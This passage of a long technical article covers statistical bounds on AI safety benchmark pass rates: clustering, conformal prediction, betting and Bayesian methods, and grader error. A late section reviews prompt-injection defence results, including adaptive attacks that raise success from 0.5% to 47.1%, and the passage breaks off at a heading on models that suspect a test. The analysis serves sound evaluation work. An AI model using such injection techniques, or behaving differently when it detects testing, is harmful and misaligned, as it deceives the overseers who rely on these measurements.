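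But long-run coverage can be correct at any pass rate. Suppose the developer calibrates on the 970 passes and 30 failures, and the released model then fails every item. The set is {pass} as long as αₜ is at least 31/1001, or about 0.031. After five misses, αₜ is 0.02625 and the set becomes {pass, fail}, which covers the next 19 failures. By then αₜ is back at 0.031, so the set returns to {pass} and misses the next failure. This cycle repeats every 20 items, so long-run coverage is 95% even though the pass rate is zero.

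The method also needs each result before it makes the next prediction, and at release there are no results from deployment. The long-run guarantee doesn't cover any single step either. Gibbs and Candès show that coverage at a given step is close to the target on average if the data follow a certain type of model and change slowly. Their later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), describes these assumptions as unrealistic and gives short-term bounds without them. These bounds still concern how well the sets are calibrated, so they don't bound the pass rate either.

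### Prompts chosen in the light of earlier results

A red-team tester who finds a weakness usually tries more prompts like the one that worked. The mix of prompts then depends on earlier results, so the series isn't stationary and the mixing bounds don't apply. Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run guarantee, but that guarantee is no more informative about the pass rate than it was before.

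A tester who has recorded the probability of choosing each prompt can use the weights of Prinster and colleagues to predict the next result. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) introduced a method for a single round, and these weights extend it to many rounds.

Estimating a pass rate requires similar records. Suppose a tester spends half of the runs on the 60 items from templates A, B and C in the invented benchmark and half on the other 940, choosing at random within each group. The model passes half of the first group and all of the second, so the expected raw pass rate is 75%, although the pass rate on the full benchmark is 97%. The tester can correct the estimate by multiplying each result by 1/(Nq), where N is the number of items and q is the probability of choosing that item. The weights are 0.12 for the first group and 1.88 for the second,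 and the expected average is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 1 × 1.88 = 0.97.

Testers who watch results arrive may also stop when the interval looks good. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out that Miller's intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance, and *CELEUS* (2026) warns that the usual intervals for adaptive testing can fail when testers check them repeatedly.

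*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) addresses both problems with a confidence sequence, a series of confidence sets that, with probability at least 95%, all contain the true average. For each candidate average, the method makes a series of bets that would not profit on average if the candidate were correct. Bets against the correct value have at most a 1/20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so the method discards every candidate whose bets reach that level, and the tester can stop at any time.

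Every question must have a known, positive probability of being chosen. If some probabilities are very small, the method must use cautious bets, which slows it down. Choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than the adaptive rules. The confidence sequence covers the average over a fixed set of questions, so on the invented benchmark it would apply to the 1,000 items and not to new templates.

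Human red-teamers can rarely state the probability with which they chose a prompt. A developer who relies on them can use their search to find failures and use a separate random sample to estimate the pass rate.

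## Computing a pass-rate bound that holds under clustering

A random sample gives an estimate of the pass rate, but the developer also needs to know how far below the estimate the true rate could be. Suppose the designers drew the 50 templates of the invented benchmark independently from one large population in which every template has equal weight. The 50 template averages are then independent observations whose expected value is the pass rate, no matter how results within a template depend on each other. Templates A, B and C average 25%, 50% and 75%, and the other 47 average 100%.

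The table gives one-sided 95% lower bounds on the pass rate, all from the same 970 passes.

| Method | Lower bound | Does it hold with 50 templates? |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson on 1,000 items | About 96% | No, it treats the items as independent |
| t interval on template averages | 93.9% | Only approximately |
| Cluster bootstrap | 93.5% | Only approximately |
| Bayesian beta-binomial model | About 93% | Depends on its model and prior |
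| Betting with a fixed bet | 89.5% | Yes |
| Chernoff-Hoeffding, relative-entropy form | 87.2% | Yes |
| Clopper-Pearson on templates with any failure | 85.2% | Yes |
| Simple Hoeffding | 79.7% | Yes |

Only the calculation for independent items supports the developer's claim of a pass rate above 95%. The developer should choose a method before seeing the results, because the highest of several 95% bounds has less than 95% confidence.

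### Clustered standard errors

Miller starts from the usual standard error for independent items, SE, and adds a term for pairs of items in the same cluster:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items i and j that share a cluster, sᵢ is the score of item i, and s̄ is the overall average. If items in a cluster tend to pass and fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error rises. If they are unrelated, the products cancel on average.

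The same quantity is easier to compute cluster by cluster. Template A has 5 passes, 14.4 fewer than the average of 19.4, and the square of that difference is about 207. The squared differences for B and C are about 88 and 19, and the 47 perfect templates add 0.36 each, or 17 in total. The sum is 332, so the clustered standard error is √332/1,000, or 1.82 percentage points, which matches the result from the design effect.

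Miller compared the two formulas on real results from Anthropic models:

| Benchmark | Clustered standard error | Ordinary standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 1.62 | 0.86 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.10 |

He concludes that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow, because they don't account for questions that share a passage.

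With equal template sizes, the developer can get almost the same standard error by treating the 50 template averages as the data. Their standard deviation is 13.0 points, and the 95th percentile of the t-distribution with 49 degrees of freedom is 1.677. The lower bound is therefore 97 − 1.677 × 13.0/√50, or 93.9%. Miller's standard error with the normal distribution gives 94.0%.

Both bounds assume that the average of 50 templates is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when 47 of the 50 values are identical. Suppose that 3% of templates in the population always fail and the rest always pass, so the true pass rate is 97%. A sample of 50 templates then has a 22% chance of containing no failing template, which makes the standard error zero and the lower bound 100%. The bound is therefore too high in 22% of such benchmarks, although it is meant to be too high in at most 5%.

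The same problem occurs with partial failures. If the population had the same mix of template averages as the invented benchmark, the t bound would exceed the true pass rate in about 18% of samples of 50 templates. The errors come from samples with unusually few failures, which have a high average and a small standard error. The t bound also depends heavily on template A, which accounts for 62% of the estimated variance. Without template A, the bound would have been 96.6%.

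### The cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates how much a result varies by drawing new samples from the observed data. In the clustered version, the developer draws 50 templates with replacement from the original 50, keeps all 20 results from each, and computes the pass rate. The developer repeats this thousands of times and takes the 5th percentile of the pass rates as the lower bound. On the invented benchmark, this bound is 93.5%.

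Drawing single items instead would break up the templates and give a bound near 96%, as if the items were independent. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, has a function that resamples whole clusters. A cluster can be repeated answers to one question or several questions about a shared passage.

The bootstrap doesn't need a formula for the standard error, which helps when the score is more complicated than an average. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions. Its resamples can't include kinds of templates that the benchmark lacks. If none of the 50 templates has a failure, every resample has a pass rate of 100%, so the lower bound is also 100%.

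Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* against using bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. His software reports no statistics below 15 items. The warning is relevant to the invented benchmark because it has only 50 independent templates, despite having 1,000 items.

### Simulations with few items

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often common intervals contain the true pass rate. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples. They drew 100 true pass rates and simulated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 data sets. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

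The first tests used independent items. With 100 items, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of their stated coverage, while Wilson and simple Bayesian intervals came close to theirs.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered items by giving each cluster its own pass rate and drawing its items' results from that rate. They compared normal, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals, each with and without an adjustment for clustering, and the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which assume independent items. Only the Bayesian interval that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. The clustered normal interval, which uses Miller's formula, contained the true rate too rarely in small samples, as did the unadjusted normal interval.

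These results are consistent with Miller's results on DROP, where the standard error is estimated from 588 clusters. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for evaluations with thousands of examples and deliberately give no sample size at which it becomes reliable.

### The Bayesian model for clusters

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantities before the analyst sees the data, and updates it with the results. The updated distribution gives a credible interval, which contains the pass rate with a stated probability if the model and the prior are right. A credible interval doesn't automatically have the coverage of a confidence interval, so Bowyer and colleagues checked its coverage by simulation.

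Their model has three levels:

- The overall pass rate θ can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand.
- Each cluster's pass rate comes from a Beta(dθ, d(1−θ)) distribution, which has mean θ. A small d means that clusters differ greatly.
- The items in a cluster are independent, given the cluster's pass rate.

The prior for d is Gamma(1, 1), an exponential distribution with mean 1. To compute the interval, the analyst draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior and weights each pair by the probability of the observed number of passes in each cluster under that pair. The analyst then resamples the pairs according to these weights and takes the percentiles of the resampled θ values.

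On the invented benchmark, the 5th percentile is about 93%. Only a few hundred of the 10,000 pairs fit the data well enough to have much weight, so the developer should draw more pairs to get a stable answer.

The prior for d favors strong clustering. In this model, the within-cluster correlation is ρ = 1/(1+d), so its prior median is 0.59. The prior probability that ρ is below 0.2 is 1.8%, and the probability that it is below 0.1 is about 0.01%. If we treat clusters as equal in size, Miller's ratios imply correlations of roughly 0.54 on DROP, 0.28 on MGSM and 0.09 on RACE-H. The prior suits DROP and the invented benchmark, where ρ is about 0.55, but it gives almost no probability to clustering as weak as on RACE-H. The data can override the prior when there are many clusters, but may not when there are only a few.

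In their simulations, Bowyer and colleagues always drew d from the Gamma(1, 1) distribution that the model assumes, so the results don't show what happens when this prior is wrong. They did vary θ, using other distributions and fixed values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, and coverage stayed close to the target. But they always drew cluster pass rates from a beta distribution. A safety benchmark could instead have a few templates that always fail among many that almost never do, and a pass rate above 0.95, the highest fixed value they tried.

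Arawjo reports that one Bayesian method for small samples, which compares two models on the same pass-or-fail items, deteriorates beyond about 125 items. This doesn't show that the clustered interval fails too, since that interval doesn't compare models, but it is a reason to test such code at the sample size the developer will use.

### HiBayES and other hierarchical tools

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general Bayesian framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It can include several levels of grouping at once, such as repeated answers within items, items within benchmarks, and benchmarks within domains. Estimates for groups with few results are based partly on data from the other groups, a method called partial pooling. The software works with logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation program.

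Luettgau and colleagues regard Miller's error bars as a starting point but object that they depend on large samples. Their rule of thumb is that conventional methods need at least 20 to 30 data points per group. Agent evaluations often have fewer because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

One of their examples uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for agents, with about ten attempts per task. Models usually passed either all attempts at a task or none. An ordinary binomial model fits this pattern poorly, so they recommend a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate. The same advice applies to the invented benchmark, where 47 of the 50 templates have only passes.

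The framework's example priors would need changing for a safety benchmark. In the first example, the prior for overall performance is centred on 50% and puts the probability of a rate above 95% at less than 1%. This may be harmless with the thousands of coding and reasoning questions in that example, but it could noticeably lower the estimate for a benchmark with 50 templates and a pass rate near 97%. Luettgau and colleagues advise analysts to state their priors and check what results they imply before fitting the model.

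The same example shows how a hierarchical model can change the target. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over questions is about 78%, while the hierarchical estimate is about halfway between the two domain scores. Luettgau and colleagues present the 78% figure as an overestimate, but it would be the right figure if the target population had the same mix of questions as the data.

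A later study by the same project, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares hierarchical Bayesian models with the cluster bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the bootstrap's estimates of the effect of reasoning shifted substantially when the amount of data changed, while the Bayesian estimates were four times less sensitive. A strong prior can keep an estimate stable even when it is wrong, so a developer who needs a 95% bound should also check coverage.

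NIST's mixed-effects models belong to the same family and provide some ways to check their assumptions.

### Bounds that hold with any number of templates

Some bounds hold for any distribution of template pass rates, as long as the templates are independent draws from one population and each template's average lies between 0 and 1.

**Chernoff-Hoeffding.** Let K be the number of templates and μ the true pass rate. The probability that the average of K templates reaches a value x above μ is at most exp(−K · D(x‖μ)), where

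D(x‖μ) = x ln(x/μ) + (1−x) ln((1−x)/(1−μ)).

D is the relative entropy, which measures how unlikely an average of x is when the pass rate is μ. In the proof, X is a template's average. For any positive λ, the curve e^(λX) lies below the straight line joining its values at X = 0 and X = 1, so its expected value is highest when the model passes either all of a template's items or none of them. Applying Markov's inequality to the exponential of λ times the sum of the averages, then choosing the λ that gives the tightest bound, yields the formula.

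The developer's lower bound is 87.2%, the smallest μ for which exp(−50 · D(0.97‖μ)) is at least 0.05. The bound uses only the number of templates and their average pass rate, so it is the same whether the failures are spread over three templates or thirty.

**Simple Hoeffding.** Replacing D(x‖μ) with the smaller quantity 2(x−μ)² gives a formula the developer can solve directly. The lower bound is 0.97 − √(ln 20 / (2 × 50)), or 79.7%. This is much lower than the relative-entropy bound because it allows for as much variation as a 50% pass rate could produce, although results vary less when nearly everything passes. A developer who can solve the relative-entropy version by computer has no reason to prefer this one.

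**Clopper-Pearson on whole templates.** The developer counts a template as failed if any of its 20 variants fails. Three of 50 templates fail, so the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the proportion of templates with no failures is 85.2%. These templates have a pass rate of 100%, and the others have pass rates of at least 0%. The overall pass rate therefore can't be lower than the proportion of templates with no failures, so the bound holds for it too.

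This method counts a template as failed whether one of its 20 variants fails or all 20 do. Adding variants can therefore lower the bound, because each new variant is another chance for a template to fail. If 6% of templates continued to contain a failure, the bound could not exceed 94%, even with thousands of templates.

The developer could instead choose one variant at random from each template and apply Clopper-Pearson to the 50 results, which are independent. The resulting bound is also valid, but it depends on which variants are drawn. On the invented benchmark, the sample would contain zero to three failures, giving lower bounds from 94.2% down to 85.2%.

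### Betting-based bounds

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas bet against each candidate pass rate in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), as Hsu and Shekhar do in their confidence sequence. In the version here, the developer fixes the bet in advance.

To show that the pass rate is above μ, a sceptic starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + X − μ for each template, where X is the template's average. If the true pass rate is μ or lower, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, so a final stake of 20 or more rules out μ with 95% confidence.

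For μ = 0.895, each perfect template multiplies the stake by 1.105, and 47 of them turn it into about 109. Templates A, B and C multiply it by 0.355, 0.605 and 0.855, which leaves slightly more than 20. The developer can rule out every pass rate below 89.5%.

This is 2.3 percentage points higher than the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, because betting accounts for the three templates having failed only partly. A larger bet would have given a slightly higher bound on these data, but the developer can't choose the bet after seeing them. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas instead adjust the bet as results arrive, using only earlier results. The bound then depends on the order of the templates, so the developer should randomise the order beforehand and keep it.

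Li, Li and Dai (2023) point out in *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* that the sequence of intervals also gives an ordinary confidence interval at any fixed sample size, so a developer with exactly 50 templates can use the method without planning to stop early. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) uses inequalities due to Vidmantas Bentkus instead to get the same kind of guarantee.

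### When no item fails

Suppose a new version of the model passes all 1,000 items. The clustered standard error is zero, and the t interval and the cluster bootstrap both give a lower bound of 100%. This is too optimistic, since the developer has tested only a sample.

If the items were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3%, because a model with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 items. If each template counts once, there are only 50 results, and the upper bound is 5.8%. Clopper-Pearson on whole templates and the relative-entropy bound both give this value.

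Adding more variants per template can't tighten the 5.8% bound without an assumption about how templates fail. If 5.8% of the templates in a population always fail and the rest always pass, a sample of 50 templates has a 5% chance of missing every failing template, whether each has 20 variants or 20,000.

The 0.3% bound is valid for a narrower claim about new variants of the same 50 templates. If the templates have different failure rates that average q, and the variants are independent draws from their templates, the probability of no failures is the product of the variants' pass probabilities. This product is at most (1−q)¹⁰⁰⁰, because a geometric mean can't exceed an arithmetic mean. Differences between the templates therefore never make the bound too low.

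Between these extremes, the answer depends on the within-template correlation, ρ. The table assumes that template pass rates follow the beta distribution used by Bowyer and colleagues and that the developer knows ρ.

| Assumed correlation ρ | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.55% |
| 0.55 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 5.8% |

A run without failures contains almost no information about ρ. The developer would have to take a value from an earlier version of the model or another benchmark, and the new model's failures might cluster differently. The full Bayesian model of Bowyer and colleagues averages over its prior for d and gives an upper bound of about 3.3%. This is lower than 5.8% mainly because the prior assigns little probability to variants of a template always agreeing.

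A developer who wants a bound without such an assumption can choose the number of templates in advance. The table gives the number needed for a 95% confidence claim when templates are independent and the developer counts a template as failed if any of its variants fails.

| Claimed pass rate | Templates needed if none fails | Templates needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
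| At least 98% | 149 | 236 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |
| At least 99.5% | 598 | 947 |

The developer must fix the number of templates before the run. A run of 299 templates with one variant each can support a claim of a 99% pass rate, but a run of 1,000 items from 50 templates can't.

The model also has to be considerably better than the claim to have a good chance of meeting it. If 99.5% of templates pass on every variant, a sample of 299 templates will all pass only about 22% of the time. Allowing one failure among 473 templates raises the probability to 32%. A developer who expects occasional failures should plan for more templates and a method that permits several failures.

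### More templates or more variants

For K templates of m variants each, the design effect formula gives the observed pass rate a variance of

(σ²/K) × (ρ + (1−ρ)/m),

where σ² is the variance of a single result. More variants reduce only the term (1−ρ)/m, which is already small on the invented benchmark.

Templates usually cost more to write than variants. Let C be the cost of a new template and c the cost of adding one variant to it, including the cost of running and grading the response. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when the number of variants per template is about

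m = √( (C/c) × (1−ρ)/ρ ).

If a template costs 100 times as much as a variant, the best number of variants per template is about 9 when ρ is 0.55 and about 32 when ρ is 0.09, which is roughly its value on RACE-H. If a template costs only ten times as much, the best number falls to about 3 and 10, respectively. The invented benchmark's 20 variants per template would therefore make sense only if templates were very expensive or variants agreed less often.

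This calculation minimises the standard error. It doesn't apply to the 5.8% bound, which only new templates can improve. If the claim covers only the existing templates, however, the developer needs new variants. Variants also help find weaknesses, since a template that fails one time in 20 will often pass a short test.

More templates would support a 95% claim for the invented benchmark if the new ones had the same mix of results. The t bound would reach 95% with about 115 templates, a betting bound with a well-chosen fixed bet with about 360, and the relative-entropy bound with 614. The t bound needs fewer templates partly because it underestimates the uncertainty, which can make it fail when few templates have failures.

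Miller recommends sampling enough answers to each question that the variance from randomness in the answers, divided by the number of answers, is much smaller than the variance between questions. For agents, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates the variance between scenarios, between instances of a scenario, and between repeated samples. If most of the variance is between scenarios, a developer should spend the budget on new scenarios.

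Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, just to make results more consistent. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero it always gives its more probable answer, which removes the randomness within each question but raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also change the pass rate, so the result may no longer describe the model as people will use it.

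To compare two models, the developer can use the difference between their scores on each item, which removes much of the variation due to item difficulty. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time requires 969 independent questions. If clustering multiplied the variance of the difference by 3.5, about the design effect he found for single scores on MGSM, the developer would need roughly 3,400 questions. He recommends estimating the variances from earlier runs, and drawing whole clusters when using only part of a benchmark for the estimate.

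None of these sample sizes allows for errors by an automatic grader. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which estimates the grader's bias from a smaller set of human labels and corrects for it. The human labels need to come from many templates, because 20 labels on variants of one template may all reveal the same grading mistake.

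## Judging a published coverage claim

Readers of a published safety score rarely have the item-level results needed to recompute a bound, but they can work out what an interval covers if the publication describes the design. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on binary outcomes such as pass or fail, typically without confidence intervals. Of the 210, 198 acknowledge uncertainty, but usually only in a disclaimer. Practical efforts to reduce it mostly concern the graders, for example by having several vote, which doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of items.

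The review's case study is AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. Its automatic grader agreed well with people when the two were compared. AIR 2024 reports an 89% refusal rate with no interval, so a reader can't tell how much that figure might change on a new set of prompts.

### Six questions

A reader of a paper, audit or system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests) can ask these questions in order.

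1. Which quantity does the interval cover? It could be the next result, the pass rate, or something less obvious, such as how often a prediction set either contains the answer or carries a warning.
2. Which population does it describe? "Similar items" could mean new variants, new templates or real requests. The system prompt, the grader and the list of attacks may also be fixed conditions.
3. What is the independent unit for that population?
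4. How many units are there? With no failures at all, a 95% confidence claim takes 59 units for a pass rate of 95% and 299 for 99%.
5. Did the authors fix the confidence level, the threshold and the method before they saw the results?
6. How did they check coverage? Randomly re-splitting the items tests the code, but only whole units held out from calibration test the claim about new units.

The interval of 95.9% to 98.1% for the invented benchmark fails at the third question, because the developer counted items instead of templates.

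### A reliability level for question answering

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) assigns a reliability level to each combination of a system and a task. The system answers every question ten times, software groups equivalent answers, and the most frequent answer counts as the system's choice. The reliability level is the number of calibration questions on which this choice is acceptable, divided by one more than the total number of calibration questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1's choice was acceptable on 474 of 500 questions, so its level is 474/501, or 94.6%.

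The number applies to a vote among ten answers. On a separate set of 500 questions, the vote was right 95.6% of the time and a single answer was right 93.6% of the time. A company that plans to ask each question once should therefore look at single-answer accuracy.

The level is also an estimate, not a lower bound. It equals 1−α for the smallest α at which the conformal set contains only the top answer, and that α is chosen from the data, as in the practice Coppola and Mazo criticise. Mouzouni acknowledges this and calculates that the level from a single calibration set overstates the true accuracy 40% to 47% of the time. The paper therefore adds a one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound for readers who need a lower bound.

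| System on GSM8K | Reliability level | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.4% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Mistral Small | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 89.8% | 87.5% |

A buyer who requires 95% accuracy would accept two of these systems based on their levels, but none based on their lower bounds. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too high, so when a buyer screens all five systems, the chance that at least one bound is too high could be as much as 25%.

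Exchangeability holds here because the calibration questions are a random selection from GSM8K. This makes them representative of GSM8K, however its designers chose the problems, but not of the questions a school's pupils would ask. Mouzouni lists three ways the assumption can fail:

- someone picks the benchmark items by hand
- the developer updates the system after calibration
- an adversary chooses the test questions after seeing the calibration set

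Grouped questions can also weaken a coverage claim. MMLU, another benchmark in the paper, covers 57 subjects, so a claim about new subjects would have at most 57 independent units, even though the calibration set has 500 questions. The paper's 100 random re-splits gave stable results, but they can't detect this clustering.

The prediction sets have a different guarantee. With a 90% target, GPT-4.1's sets on MMLU met the guarantee for 98.0% of questions but contained an acceptable answer for only 83.8%. The rest of the 98.0% comes from a flag meaning that possibly none of the sampled answers is right, which also counts as success. The flag appeared on 88.6% of questions, including every question on which all ten answers agreed. Like {pass, fail} on the invented benchmark, a set with this flag can satisfy the guarantee without telling the user much.

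Mouzouni also reports coverage of at least 94.9% on "solvable" questions in all 15 main combinations of model and benchmark. A question counts as solvable if at least one of up to 20 answers was acceptable. Nobody can tell which questions are solvable before grading the answers, so this figure helps diagnose errors but can't support a promise about coverage in deployment.

### Thresholds for false alarms

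Conformal prediction is better suited to limiting false alarms. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use it to set the threshold for email filters that look for phishing. A language model gives each email a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The analyst then compares a new email with 2,000 emails known to be legitimate:

p = (1 + number of legitimate emails with an equal or higher score) / 2,001

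The filter raises an alarm if p is at most α. For α = 0.01, it does so when at most 19 of the 2,000 legitimate emails scored at least as high as the new one. If the new email is legitimate and exchangeable with the calibration emails, the probability of an alarm is at most 1%.

This claim does well on most of the six questions. It concerns the next legitimate email, which is the kind of future result conformal prediction covers. The target is fixed in advance, the scoring model doesn't change after calibration, and calibration and testing use separate emails. The table shows the filters' false alarm rate on 3,911 legitimate test emails and the share of phishing and spam emails they caught.

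| Scoring model | False alarms, ordinary threshold | False alarms, conformal | Caught, ordinary threshold | Caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The guarantee doesn't cover the last column. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so the choice of conformal threshold was between one that was too lenient and one that missed almost half of the bad emails. Averaging three randomised GPT-4o scores for each email produced 105 different values, and the share of bad emails caught rose to 73.2% with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

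The 4.0% false-alarm rate for Claude Sonnet 4 is suspicious, because the ordinary threshold was supposed to allow at most 1% on a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails. If it flagged 17 or fewer of those, it would be extremely unlikely to flag about 156 of 3,911 test emails drawn from the same population. Either the two sets differed, or the rule for choosing the threshold flagged a whole block of emails with tied scores. If ties were the cause, part of the conformal method's advantage comes from handling them carefully, which an ordinary threshold could also do.

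The 1% is also an average over calibration sets. With 2,000 calibration emails and no ties, one set in 20 would give a false-alarm rate above about 1.4%. An operator who wants 95% confidence in the 1% limit could raise an alarm only when at most 12 legitimate emails, instead of 19, score at least as high as the new one.

The population is the weakest part of the claim. The legitimate emails come from public collections, and a simple text classifier could tell which collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy. A company's own mail could differ from these collections at least as much as they differ from each other. Bista and colleagues note that if the total variation distance between calibration and deployment emails is ε, the limit on false alarms rises from α to α + ε. With α at 1%, a distance of 0.02 would raise the limit to 3%. The company could avoid this by calibrating on its own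 recent mail, treating each thread as one unit if emails in a thread get similar scores.

Calibrating on attacks to limit the number that get through would be harder to justify, because attackers have much more reason than legitimate senders to change how they write when a company installs a filter.

### Intervals for attack success rates

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) train language models to ignore prompt injections and report how often attacks still succeed. They include approximate 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals, which they compute by converting each rounded percentage back into a count. The table shows the results for their 70-billion-parameter model on four tests.

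| Test | Successful attacks | Published 95% interval | What the attempts share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 1 of 208 | 0.01% to 2.65% | One injected instruction |
| SEP | 366 of 9,160 | 3.60% to 4.42% | Each has its own injected instruction |
| AgentDojo | 18 of 949 | 1.13% to 2.98% | 97 user tasks, each paired with several injection tasks |
| WASP, attacker's task completed | 0 of 84 | 0% to 4.30% | Two user tasks, each paired with the same 42 injections |

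Converting percentages back into counts works well for the small tests, where only one count matches the published figure. It is less precise for TaskTracker, which has 31,134 samples and a reported success rate of 0.2%. Any count from 47 to 77 rounds to that rate, so the interval's limits could lie anywhere from about 0.11% to 0.31%. The published interval runs from 0.15% to 0.26%.

The larger problem is deciding what counts as an independent unit. WASP tests agents that browse the web, and its 84 attacks pair 42 injections with only two user tasks. For a claim about new injections on those same two tasks, there are 42 units and the upper limit is 8.4%. For a claim about new user tasks, there are only two units, and the upper limit from two clean results is 84%. AgentDojo also pairs injections with user tasks, so its published interval is too narrow for a claim about new attacks or new user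 tasks. Chen and colleagues have released their AgentDojo logs, so a reader could regroup the results by task.

In AlpacaFarm, all 208 attacks have the same goal, which is to make the model print a particular word. The interval therefore applies only to new documents attacked with that goal. On SEP, where every attack has a different goal, the success rate was 4.0%, above the 2.65% upper limit of AlpacaFarm's interval. The documents and the rules for scoring success also differ, so the goals may not explain all of the gap.

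A coverage claim also depends on the list of attacks tested. Chen and colleagues tried six standard ways of phrasing each AlpacaFarm injection and counted a success if any of them worked. When they gave an attacker access to the model's internals and up to 500 rounds of optimisation on the same 208 examples, the success rate rose from 0.5% to 47.1%. They acknowledge that the defence remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

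Even a one-sentence change to the test setup can move the rate outside its interval. InjecAgent tests agents that use software tools. When the setup repeated the user's request after the untrusted data as a reminder, the model's attack success rate was 0.5%, with an interval of 0.15% to 1.10%. Without the reminder, the rate was 2.1%.

The evidence is stronger for the claim that the training helped. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 14.7% for the original model to 1.9%. If the design effect were 9.3, as in the earlier illustration of a crossed design, the 949 pairs would be equivalent to about 102 independent ones, but the reduction would still be more than three standard errors. On WASP, attackers completed their task twice in 84 attempts against the original model and never against the trained one. Two successes are too few to show a reduction on that measure.

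### Errors outside the interval

A confidence bound accounts for random variation in which units are drawn, but not for errors that affect every possible draw.

Mouzouni had GPT-4.1 grade answers without showing it the correct ones. It marked between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers as correct, depending on the benchmark and the model being graded. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it marked 91.5% of 82 solutions as correct, but only 64.6% passed the tests. A one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound computed from GPT-4.1's grades would be about 84%, nearly 20 points above the share that passed.

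The same error rates would lower the invented benchmark's pass rate. If its grader never rejected an acceptable response but approved 38% of unacceptable ones, the 30 recorded failures would represent about 48 real ones, and the corrected pass rate would be 95.2%. If the grader approved 94% of unacceptable responses, the 30 recorded failures would represent 500 real ones, and the corrected pass rate would be 50%.

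A judge can approve about the right share of answers and still misjudge many of them. On a set of film recommendation questions, GPT-4.1 approved 73.6% of answers and 75.2% were correct, yet its verdicts were right for only 60% of the answers. Its wrong approvals and wrong rejections nearly cancelled out, which might not happen with another model. GPT-4.1's reliability level of 96.8% on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, has a related weakness because GPT-4.1 also graded the answers. The lower bound of 95.3% therefore applies to how often the model approves its own top answer.

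**Training on test items.** Training data taken from the internet may include benchmark items. Suppose a model has seen 25 of the 50 templates and passes every variant of them, but passes only 94% of items from the other 25. Its observed pass rate is 97%, but its rate on new templates is 94%. Testing more variants of the same 50 templates would only make the 97% look more certain. To measure the gap, the developer needs templates written after training ended and kept private.

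**Choosing the benchmark afterwards.** If a developer computes valid 95% lower bounds on ten independent benchmarks, the chance that at least one is too high can reach 40%. The developer might then publish only the most flattering result. Using 99.5% confidence for each bound would correct for this, and would lower the relative-entropy bound on the invented benchmark from 87.2% to 82.3%. A reader can apply the correction only if the developer discloses how many benchmarks it ran. No such correction helps if the designers dropped the templates that the model failed.

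### Models that suspect a test

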